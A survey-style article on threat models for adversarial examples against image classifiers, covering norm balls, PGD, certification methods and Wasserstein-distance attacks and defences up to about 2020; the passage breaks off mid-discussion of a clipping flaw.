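# Adversarial threat models beyond norm balls: Wasserstein distance and perturbation sets learned from data

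## Norm balls and the case against them, up to 2018

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing the pixels of a correctly labeled picture by amounts too small for a person to notice could make a good classifier return a different label. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. A large research field has since grown around producing such inputs and training classifiers to withstand them.

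No classifier can or should withstand every change to its input, since a large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which should get a different label. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do. A full threat model covers the attacker's goal (one particular wrong label, or any wrong label), knowledge (the model's internal weights, or only its answers) and allowed changes to the input. Most papers on image classifiers define the threat model almost entirely by the allowed changes. They specify these with a perturbation set, written S(x), which contains the changed versions of an input x on which the classifier should keep its answer.

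For years S(x) was almost always a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of x, where distance is computed from pixel differences. Two projects at Carnegie Mellon University tried to replace it, one in 2019 with a distance based on moving pixel mass and one in 2020 with sets learned from examples. But the norm ball had considerable advantages, and most of the field's methods depend on its shape.

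### The ball and its conveniences

Let h be a classifier, y the correct label for x, and the loss a number that is low when h gives y confidently and high when it does not. The attacker's problem is then to

maximize loss(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x).

Locus Lab, Zico Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon, sets the problem out in this form, and nothing in it fixes what S(x) contains. A norm ball fills the gap with S(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε}, where ε is the radius and p selects the way of measuring size. Three choices are common:

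- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may move by up to ε, all of them at once.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the list of pixel changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale: a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.
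- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A radius of 1.0 buys one pixel changed by 255 levels, or 255 pixels changed by a single level.

Norm balls were appealing partly because projecting onto them is easy. Attack algorithms repeatedly use projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value, and for the ℓ2 ball, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε. Both are one-line formulas. The ℓ1 ball requires a sort and a threshold, which is still fast. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) contrasts norm balls with the Wasserstein ball, where even measuring the distance between two images requires solving an optimization problem.

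A norm ball also lets researchers make a claim that others can try to refute. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated the guarantee before designing the training method, then published their code and invited others to break the models. Many earlier defences came without a stated guarantee, so nobody could say exactly what it would take to defeat them.

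Finally, the ball served as a rough stand-in for "imperceptible". Two images that are close enough in a norm look alike, but the converse fails. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that a slightly rotated picture looks much the same to a person but can be very far from the original in pixel distance. Most people in the field knew this. Mądry's group called richer notions of similarity an important direction for research, and lecture notes from MIT described the choice of perturbation set as domain-specific.

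### Attacking and training inside the ball

Most of the experiments use two small benchmarks. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes, including frogs, ships and lorries.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In its ℓ∞ form it runs as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point inside the ball.
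2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball and return to step 2.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ loss(h(xₜ), y))). Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3. This radius is large, given that any ε above 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

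PGD is a local search on a loss function with many local maxima, so it is not guaranteed to find the worst point. The case for trusting it is empirical. Mądry's group ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

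At each step, adversarial training runs PGD on each image in a training batch against the network's current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It seeks the weights that minimize the average, over the data, of the maximum loss within S(x). By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for improving the weights. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but in practice the worst-case loss falls steadily.

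Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack. An ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single gradient step of the attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unchanged images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tried. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and 45.8%, respectively.

Such numbers are robust accuracies, meaning accuracy under a particular attack, and each is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. The same MNIST network scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, and four points lower against PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran 200 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points on a picture of an eight,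 and the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball, with ε = 0.1, found an image that the network classified as a two.

### Two kinds of certificate

A certificate removes this doubt because it is a proof that no member of S(x) changes the classifier's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists.

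Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal's group refined, does arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers. Each pixel starts with a range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and together these ranges form a box that is exactly the ℓ∞ ball. The method then computes a new box for each layer of the network. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, the new box has centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where μ and r are the centre and half-width of the previous box and |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the method applies the function to both ends of each range. The final box gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's score. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the network classifies every input in the ball correctly.

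The bounds are safe but often loose, because a box doesn't represent which quantities depend on the same pixel. Suppose two units both copy one pixel. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −2ε and 2ε. The looseness grows over many layers, and for an ordinary network the final bounds are usually worthless. Gowal and colleagues found that training could fix much of this. When they added the worst-case scores to the training loss and slowly raised ε from zero, the network learned weights for which the simple bounds were tight. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network.

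Their verified error, the share of test images they could not verify, was 2.23% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 8.05% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 it was 67.96% (a certified accuracy of about 32%). They computed these figures with a slower exact solver and counted an image as a failure when the solver ran out of time. On a downscaled version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the verified error was 93.87% at a radius of one brightness level.

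Randomized smoothing takes another route and makes no attempt to reason about the network's interior. It builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f by majority vote: add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, run f on every noisy copy, and return the most frequent label. Earlier work by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues had shown that the vote yields an ℓ2 guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved the exact size of that guarantee early in 2019. If the winning class takes at least a share p of the votes, and one assumes the worst about the runner-up by giving it all the rest, the answer of g cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

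R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, a bare majority gives a certified radius close to 0. With σ = 0.25, a share of 80% gives a certified radius of about 0.21, and a share of 99% gives about 0.58.

The proof bounds how far the winner's share can fall when an attacker shifts the image by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the winner a share p at x, the share falls furthest for one whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the share at the shifted image is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

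The procedure estimates p because it cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. Cohen's group drew 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to count its votes. They then used a lower confidence bound for p and abstained if the bound did not exceed one half. The chance of issuing a false certificate was at most 0.1%. Sampling also limits the certified radius, since even a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies only about 3.8σ. Certifying one full-size ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, but no other certificate had worked at that scale. Certified accuracy was 49% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0.

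Cohen and colleagues also proved that, if only f's vote shares are known, the guarantee holds on exactly an ℓ2 ball and cannot be extended to any larger set containing that ball. This shape follows from the Gaussian noise, not from what an attacker might want to do to a photograph.

### Rotations, eyeglasses and road signs

The first objections to the norm ball came from experiments. Engstrom and colleagues rotated test images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three numbers describe any such change, the angle and the two shifts, so the team could try a grid of 775 combinations per image. They compared this grid with a gradient-based search over the same three numbers, and with an attacker who tries ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst.

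| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged images | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random tries | Full grid | Full grid, ℓ∞-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 | not reported |

The last column shows that adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it left the network far worse off than ordinary training did. The gradient column shows that 200 gradient steps did worse than ten random guesses on every dataset, because the loss has many poor local maxima as a function of angle and shift. PGD's reliability on pixel balls therefore may not extend to other sets.

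These results concern changes that preserve an image's content but can be plainly visible, such as a 30° rotation. Even without an attacker, a single random rotation and shift cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61%. Cropped corners do not explain the loss of accuracy, since the grid search still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.6% on images padded so that nothing was lost. Training on the worst of ten random transformations, and taking a vote over several transformed copies at test time, raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

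Norm balls were also a poor fit for attacks on physical objects. Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with specially patterned eyeglass frames, and Eykholt and colleagues fooled road-sign classifiers with stickers and graffiti-like markings. These changes have to be visible to people nearby, because a camera must pick them up at varying distances and in varying light. Some of this work described them as norm-bounded changes with a very large radius, but Wong and colleagues suggest that a different threat model would describe them more naturally.

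### Whose attack is this?

The fullest criticism came in July 2018 from a group at Google Brain and Princeton. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, took the security language of the field at its word and looked for the attackers. They start from the broad definition of an adversarial example, under which what matters is that an adversary supplied the input. Whether it resembles some earlier input is a further question, and the answer depends on what the adversary is trying to achieve. They sort attackers by the inputs open to them:

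- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a given input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the input is given, but any change will do if the content survives. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers will put up with it.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may make anything that looks or sounds ordinary, such as a disguise that a guard would not question.
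- Content-constrained input: anything that carries the payload. Spam must still advertise and malware must still run.
- Unconstrained input: anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues named real systems with plausible or actual attackers for the last four. They found no compelling case for the first, which is the closest match to a small norm ball. Stealth often helps an attacker, but an attacker who cannot make an invisible change will make a visible one or start from a different input. Yet well over fifty papers used what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may alter it within an ℓp ball.

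They then went through the examples those papers gave as motivation. In each, the attacker has an easier option that lies outside the norm ball. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A person trying to pass a face-recognition checkpoint with a guard on duty does better with a good prosthetic disguise than with odd glasses that fool only the machine. Drivers who want to evade speed cameras can buy a clear spray that is meant to overexpose the number plate in photographs.

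They argue that the norm would be a poor measure even for an attacker who did need to stay invisible. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible but produces a large change in any ℓp norm, and images at equal ℓ2 distance from an original can range from nearly identical to badly degraded.

Their most awkward point for the defences is the "test set attack", in which the adversary submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unmodified images after adversarial training, compared with 4.8% after normal training.

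Gilmer's group also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, again from Mądry's group, against an attacker whose only constraint was to keep the digit readable. When the attacker could change background pixels freely, accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker with no access to the model's weights needed a median of six tries to cause an error by drawing a line across the image at a random angle.

Defenders of the ball can reply that it was only ever a minimal test. A model that fails inside a small ball also fails inside every larger set that contains it, because an attacker who may repaint the background may also add faint noise instead. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a stronger adversary can always imitate a weaker one, and that a change nobody can detect preserves the content by definition. Mądry's group had called robustness to well-defined adversaries a "stepping stone". Ian Goodfellow,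 who had helped to introduce the ℓ∞ version and was one of Gilmer's co-authors, also had a practical reason for using the ball. Every image in a small enough ball has the same label as the image at its centre, so researchers can score a model on endless new inputs without paying anyone to label them. He and his colleagues had meant it as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones.

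The reply is sound when a classifier fails against norm-bounded attacks, but much weaker when it withstands them. A classifier whose predictions can be changed by faint, carefully chosen noise has learned something wrong, whether or not anyone would exploit the flaw. But by 2018 there was little support for the hope that solutions would carry over to other threats. The best ℓ∞ defences amounted to training directly on the ℓ∞ metric, and the rotation results and the background attack both show how narrow the resulting protection was. The containment argument also assumes that the attacker can set each pixel individually. An attacker using stickers cannot do that, so for physical attacks the ball is not even a subset of the real threat.

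Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about defences that reduce ordinary accuracy. They held that any rise in test error should count as a loss of security. He thought the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present, and pointed to a comparison in which one ℓ∞ defence was worth having only if attackers using that threat model were present at least 7.1% of the time. Neither side had data on how often deployed systems face such attackers.

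Gilmer's group wanted to replace the standard rules with "proxy metrics", measurable stand-ins for conditions such as "preserves the content", but expected these to be hard to build. A small norm ball leaves out most of the changes that matter, and one large enough to include them also includes pictures of other things. The first of the Carnegie Mellon proposals kept the ball but changed the distance to one under which a one-pixel shift counts as small.

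## 2019: attacks bounded by Wasserstein distance

In February 2019 Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed limiting an attacker's changes to an image by their Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness moves and how far. If each pixel's brightness is a pile of sand, the distance is the least work needed to turn one image into another by carrying sand between piles, where work is the amount of sand times the distance carried. For this reason it is also called the earth mover's distance. Researchers had long used the idea to compare images. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 article on image resolution, and a well-known article from 2000 applied it to image retrieval. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter presented their work in June 2019 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

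The attack is still PGD inside a ball around x, except that the ball now contains the images within a given Wasserstein distance of x. This change turns projection from a line of arithmetic into an optimization problem with hundreds of thousands of unknowns, even for a small image.

### The least cost of moving brightness

Let x and y be images with n pixels each, with each image's pixel values scaled to add up to 1. Let Cᵢⱼ be the cost of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j. In the experiments, this is the straight-line distance between the two pixels, so it is 1 for horizontal or vertical neighbors, about 1.41 for diagonal neighbors, and 0 when i = j.

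A transport plan Π is a table with n rows and n columns, in which Πᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. Row i must add up to xᵢ, since pixel i has exactly that much mass to send (including whatever it keeps). Column j must add up to yⱼ, the mass that pixel j should end up with. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that meets both conditions:

d(x, y) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, subject to Π1 = x and Πᵀ1 = y.

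Here 1 is a column of ones, so Π1 lists the row sums of Π and Πᵀ1 lists its column sums. The objective and constraints are linear in Π, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly but slowly at this size.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around an image x contains every y with d(x, y) ≤ ε. At ε = 0.1, for example, an attacker may move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels, or 1% by ten. In colour images, mass may move only within its own red, green or blue channel.

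Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference from a norm ball with a strip of six pixels. The three on the left are lit and the three on the right are black, so x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Compare two changes:

| Change | Result | Wasserstein distance | Largest change to one pixel (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift everything one pixel right | (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/3 |
| Flatten to uniform grey | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | 1.5 | 1/6 |

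The shift moves three portions of 1/3 by one pixel each, for a total transport cost of 1. To flatten the strip into the grey image, each lit pixel keeps half its mass and sends the other half, 1/6, three places to the right, for a total cost of 3 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.5. No plan has a lower cost, because the mass that must cross the successive gaps between neighbouring pixels is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, which also adds up to 1.5.

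The two measures therefore rank the changes in opposite order. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/6 contains the featureless grey strip but not the shifted pattern, and a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 does the reverse. The ℓ∞ norm also doesn't measure how far the pattern moves. Shifting it by three pixels instead of one still changes no pixel by more than 1/3, although the Wasserstein distance rises from 1 to 3. The ℓ1 norm, however, ranks the changes in the same order as the Wasserstein distance, with the shift at 2/3 and the grey strip at 1.

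### Projected Sinkhorn

Suppose that a gradient step has taken the attacker to a point w outside the ball, and call its projection z. Since membership of the ball depends on a transport plan, the search for z has to cover plans as well as images:

minimize ½‖w − z‖² over z and Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x, Πᵀ1 = z and Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ ≤ ε.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so Π has 614,656 entries. PGD needs a new projection after every step for every image, and general-purpose solvers are far too slow for that.

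Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding an entropy term. The new objective is

(λ/2)‖w − z‖² + Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ,

with the same constraints. The added sum is lowest when mass is spread evenly over many routes, so it favours diffuse plans over sparse ones. In return, the best plan is now unique and follows from a short formula. The constant λ sets the balance. A large λ brings the answer close to the true projection but slows the algorithm and can cause numerical overflow. Wong's group used λ = 1,000 on MNIST and 3,000 on CIFAR-10.

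The solution works through dual variables, which are prices attached to the constraints. There are three kinds here. Each source pixel i has a price αᵢ, each destination pixel j has a price βⱼ, and a single number ψ ≥ 0 is the price of distance. For any setting of the prices, the best plan is

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ).

The middle factor discourages long moves. If ψ = 3, a one-pixel move gets about 5% of the weight that staying put gets, and a two-pixel move about 0.25%. The algorithm adjusts one kind of price at a time, holding the others fixed:

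1. Set αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1 + βⱼ). Row i of the plan now adds up to exactly xᵢ.
2. Set βⱼ = λwⱼ − W(λ exp(λwⱼ) · Σᵢ exp(αᵢ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1)), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of t · exp(t). The mass arriving at pixel j now equals wⱼ − βⱼ/λ.
3. Compute the plan's cost, Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ. If it is over ε, raise ψ, and if it is under, lower ψ, but never below zero. The size of the adjustment comes from Newton's method, which divides the overspend by Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ².
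4. Repeat until the prices settle, then read off the image as z = w − β/λ.

The name comes from Sinkhorn's iteration, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both match given totals. The first update is such a rescaling. The second is different because the column totals are the unknown image that the algorithm computes. Wu, Wang and Yu noted in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that nobody had established how fast the procedure converges.

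Every update sums over all pairs of the image's n pixels, so an iteration takes on the order of n² operations. Wong's group reduced this with local transport plans, which let a pixel send mass only within the 5 × 5 square centred on it. With k × k squares, an iteration takes on the order of nk² operations. The plan for an MNIST image then has 19,600 entries instead of 614,656, and the plan for one channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 25,600 instead of about a million. Any local plan is also valid in the full problem, so the attack still produces images inside the original ball, but it cannot find those that require moving mass farther.

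The entropy term also leaves the budget constraint in place, so at convergence z lies inside the ball, but it may not be the point of the ball nearest to w. For example, take a two-pixel image x = (0.8, 0.2), with w = (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1. The true projection moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the second and gives (0.7, 0.3). The entropy term pushes the plan to use every route, including the one back from the second pixel to the first. The plan might send 0.08 one way and 0.02 the other, which uses the whole budget of 0.1 but changes each pixel by only 0.06. Wong and colleagues describe the projection as approximate in their ICML abstract, and the size of this shortfall later mattered a great deal for the defences.

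The entropy term also seems to explain why the perturbations in their pictures traced the shapes of the objects. They had noticed this pattern, and it looked like an appealing property of the new distance because ℓ∞ noise covers the background as readily as the object. According to Wu and colleagues, the entropy term makes every pixel send some mass to its neighbours. These flows cancel wherever brightness is even, but at an edge there is a net flow from the bright side to the dark side, which produces an outline. When Wu's group increased the entropy term in an attack of their own, the outlines appeared, and when they reduced it, the attack moved only a few scattered pixels.

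### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers at a Wasserstein radius of 0.1. One was trained normally, one was certified against small ℓ∞ changes, and one was adversarially trained against the new attack.

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unchanged images (%) | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.7 | 3 |
| Certified for ℓ∞ | 66 | 61 |
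| Adversarially trained on Wasserstein attacks | 80.7 | 76 |

On MNIST, the attack changed a standard classifier's answer 50% of the time at radius 0.5 and 94% at radius 1. Hu and colleagues later ran the same attack on their own standard MNIST network and needed an average radius of 0.443 to cause an error, which agrees well with these results.

The radii are much larger on MNIST partly because a digit has little mass to move. In a digit with 100 white pixels, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move ten pixels' worth of white by one position. In an evenly lit 32 × 32 picture, the same radius lets the attacker move about 100 pixels' worth. Radii are therefore hard to compare across datasets.

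The 3% figure is more reliable than the 76% figure. A successful attack produces an actual misclassified image, which later work cannot undo, so the finding that ordinary classifiers fail under small movements of brightness was secure from the start. The 76% was only an upper bound, and the attack behind it used an approximate projection. In 2020, Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues independently overturned the 76% figure with stronger attacks.

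The middle row of the table fits less well with the claim that Wasserstein attacks need their own defence. That model was not trained against them, yet it lost only about 5 points, roughly as many as the model trained on the attack itself. One explanation is that protection against ℓ∞ noise carried over almost fully to the Wasserstein ball, although it lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly 29 points. Another is that the attack was too weak to reveal a difference between the two defences. The 2019 experiments could not separate these explanations because they had no exact projection to compare with.

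Adversarial training used a range of radii instead of a single one. Wu and colleagues report ranges of 0.01 to 0.38 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 to 2.1 for MNIST. The experiments used images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. A full transport plan for an ImageNet-sized image, with 224 × 224 pixels and three channels, would have billions of entries. Wu's group was the first to report Wasserstein attacks at that scale.

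### Why interval bounds become vacuous

A certificate would have established what attacks the defended model could withstand. But interval bound propagation, the main tool for certifying networks against ℓ∞ changes, can't be usefully applied to changes bounded by Wasserstein distance. Wong and colleagues described certifying networks against such changes as an open problem.

For an ℓ∞ ball, the method starts from narrow pixel ranges, about 6% of the brightness scale on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For a Wasserstein ball, each pixel's range must include every value the pixel could take if the attacker spent the whole budget on it. In a 32 × 32 grey image with every pixel at half brightness, each pixel holds 1/1024 of the mass. Turning one pixel black moves that much mass to its neighbours, and turning it white takes the same amount from them. Either change amounts to a Wasserstein distance of about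 0.001. At a radius of 0.001, a hundredth of the one in the CIFAR-10 experiments, every pixel's range therefore already runs from black to white.

The smallest box around the ball then contains every possible picture, so a network could pass the check only by giving them all the same label. The box ignores two constraints that keep the ball small: the pixels share one budget, and any brightness one pixel gains must come from another.

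MNIST is little better. In a digit of 100 white pixels, emptying or filling one pixel by moving mass one place gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. With a radius of 0.1, the attacker could also turn a black pixel white ten places from the nearest stroke, a range that covers most of the frame. Local transport plans would shorten that range to two places in each direction, but the pixels on and around the digit, which the classifier relies on, could still take any value from black to white.

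Training cannot fix the interval bounds here as it did for Gowal's group, because the intervals are already useless before the first layer. Bounds on a Wasserstein ball have to track the transport plan or something like it. The first certificate for this ball, which came later in 2019, used randomized smoothing instead of intervals.

### Moving whole images instead of pixels

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) had already given a certificate based on Wasserstein distance, but it applied the distance to the distribution from which the data come rather than to individual images. The mass being moved is probability, and the attacker moves whole images around in the space of all images. Wong and colleagues carefully distinguished the two uses, since the shared name can cause confusion.

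The transport cost of moving one image z₀ to another, z, is typically the squared norm of their pixel differences, so a one-pixel shift counts as just as large a change as it does under a norm bound. The formulation does let the attacker divide the perturbation unevenly among images, because ρ limits only the average cost over the whole distribution. An attacker may leave 99% of the images alone and change each of the rest at a cost of 100ρ.

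Searching over all distributions sounds hopeless, but a duality theorem reduces it to one problem per image. Define the robust surrogate loss

φ(z₀) = max over z of {loss(z) − γ · c(z, z₀)},

where c is the cost and γ ≥ 0 is a penalty on moving. For every γ, the worst average loss within budget ρ is at most γρ plus the average of φ. If γ is large enough compared with how quickly the gradient of the loss changes from one image to a nearby one, the expression in braces has a single peak, and simple gradient ascent finds it. That makes φ computable and the bound a true certificate, apart from a statistical allowance for estimating it from a sample. The training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. It also needs smooth activation functions, because with ReLU finding the maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is expected to exist.

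The certificate covers only the average loss, so it gives no assurance about any particular image. It holds for every budget ρ but is tight only at the level of robustness that training achieved. A large γ corresponds to a weak attacker and so keeps that level low, which is still the main difficulty. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that a penalty large enough for the guarantee keeps the attacked images so close to the originals that the model gains little robustness. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that ranking models by worst-case average loss can contradict ranking them by robust accuracy.

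### How much translation fits in the ball

Wong and colleagues aimed to do more than introduce a new attack. They wrote in their preprint's abstract that the costs of moving pixel mass "naturally cover" ordinary manipulations such as scaling, rotation, translation and distortion. The ICML version uses the safer phrase "can naturally represent". A transport plan can describe any of these changes, but whether a given ball contains them depends on their transport cost.

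If a digit shifts by d pixels and nothing leaves the frame, the Wasserstein distance between the two images is exactly d, whatever the digit looks like. It is at most d because moving every unit of mass d pixels turns one image into the other. It is at least d because the mass must travel, on average, at least as far as the digit's centre of mass, which moves d pixels. The radius of 0.1 used for the main CIFAR-10 result therefore allows a shift of a tenth of a pixel.

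Hu and colleagues measured the average cost of several such changes over the test sets:

| Average Wasserstein cost | Shift by 5% of width | Shift by 20% | Rotate by 5° | Rotate by 20° | Mild blur (3 pixels wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The smallest of the CIFAR-10 changes has a Wasserstein distance of 0.8, eight times the radius at which Wong's group reported the 76%. The two scales may not match exactly, because Hu's definition adds up the distances for the three colour channels, but even a third of 0.8 is well above the radius of 0.1. A ball of that radius contains faint, local rearrangements of brightness and almost none of the changes that motivated it.

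The MNIST radii were larger, and a ball of radius 1 contains every one-pixel shift of a digit. But those shifts rarely fool the classifier. Hu's standard MNIST network still scored 97.8% after a 5% shift, down from 98.9%, whereas the 2019 attack succeeded 94% of the time at radius 1, so it must have been finding other rearrangements within that radius. Local transport plans narrow the search further. As Hu and colleagues point out, a 5 × 5 plan cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels, and the 2017 rotation and translation experiments used shifts of up to three.

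Enlarging the ball to include those shifts brings back the familiar problem that it also includes images whose correct label has changed. At radius 3, the attacker could move a third of a digit's ink by nine pixels, which is enough to redraw it. Even radius 1 may be too large. Closing the top of a 4 to make a 9 takes roughly an eighth of the ink, moved an average of four pixels, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, and a classifier should change its answer to such an image. The Wasserstein distance does rank a small shift below a fade to grey, as a person would, but it doesn't distinguish a shift from a change of digit that involves the same amount of movement.

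What distinguishes the shift is that all the mass moves together. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the variance of the displacements in the plan,

Σ Πᵢⱼ‖j − i‖² − ‖Σ Πᵢⱼ(j − i)‖²,

where i and j now stand for pixel positions. This is zero for a pure translation and positive when different parts of the image move in different ways. Unfortunately the constraint is not convex, so it doesn't fit into the projection method, and they left it as an idea for later work.

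They also tested the hope directly, by training classifiers on a stronger version of the attack at radii that grew from 0.1 to 10 and then applying ordinary shifts, rotations and blurs. On MNIST the training barely helped. After a 20% shift the adversarially trained network scored 49.3% and a standard one 48.3%, and at smaller shifts the adversarially trained network was worse. On CIFAR-10 it was about 10 points worse on every shift, since its accuracy on unchanged images was lower, though it gained 6.5 points on rotations of 20°. The only large improvement was on blurred CIFAR-10 images, from 35.1% to 69.5% for the mildest blur. Hu and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to the defence, which was not robust at a large enough radius, and partly to a threat model that allows too many kinds of movement. The blur result fits the second explanation. Blurring spreads each pixel's mass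 over its neighbours, as does an attack whose projection includes an entropy term, so blurred images probably resembled the training examples more than shifted or rotated ones did.

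## 2019 to 2020: flaws, stronger attacks and a first certificate

The 2019 definition of the Wasserstein ball applies to images whose pixel values add up to 1. Real images have other totals, so the method first divides each pixel by the image's total, which means the distance ignores differences in overall brightness. In 2020 Hu and colleagues at Microsoft Research showed that an attacker could exploit this by dividing every pixel of the MNIST test digits by 30. Each dimmed digit is identical to its original after normalization, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero. However, the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2019 misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits.

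The attack is cruder than that figure suggests, because dividing by 30 leaves a white pixel at about 8 on the 0–255 scale, and a person would struggle to read the digit too. The written definition allowed nearly black copies of every picture at zero Wasserstein distance, but the attack of Wong and colleagues never used this loophole because their code scaled each attacked image back to its original pixel total.

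### Clipping and the repaired ball

The other flaw was in the code. Valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but projection can push them outside that range, so the 2019 attack clipped each pixel back into range afterward. Clipping is harmless for an ℓp ball because it only moves pixels closer to their original values, but for a Wasserstein ball it deletes mass, and the normalization then changes every other pixel's share of the total.

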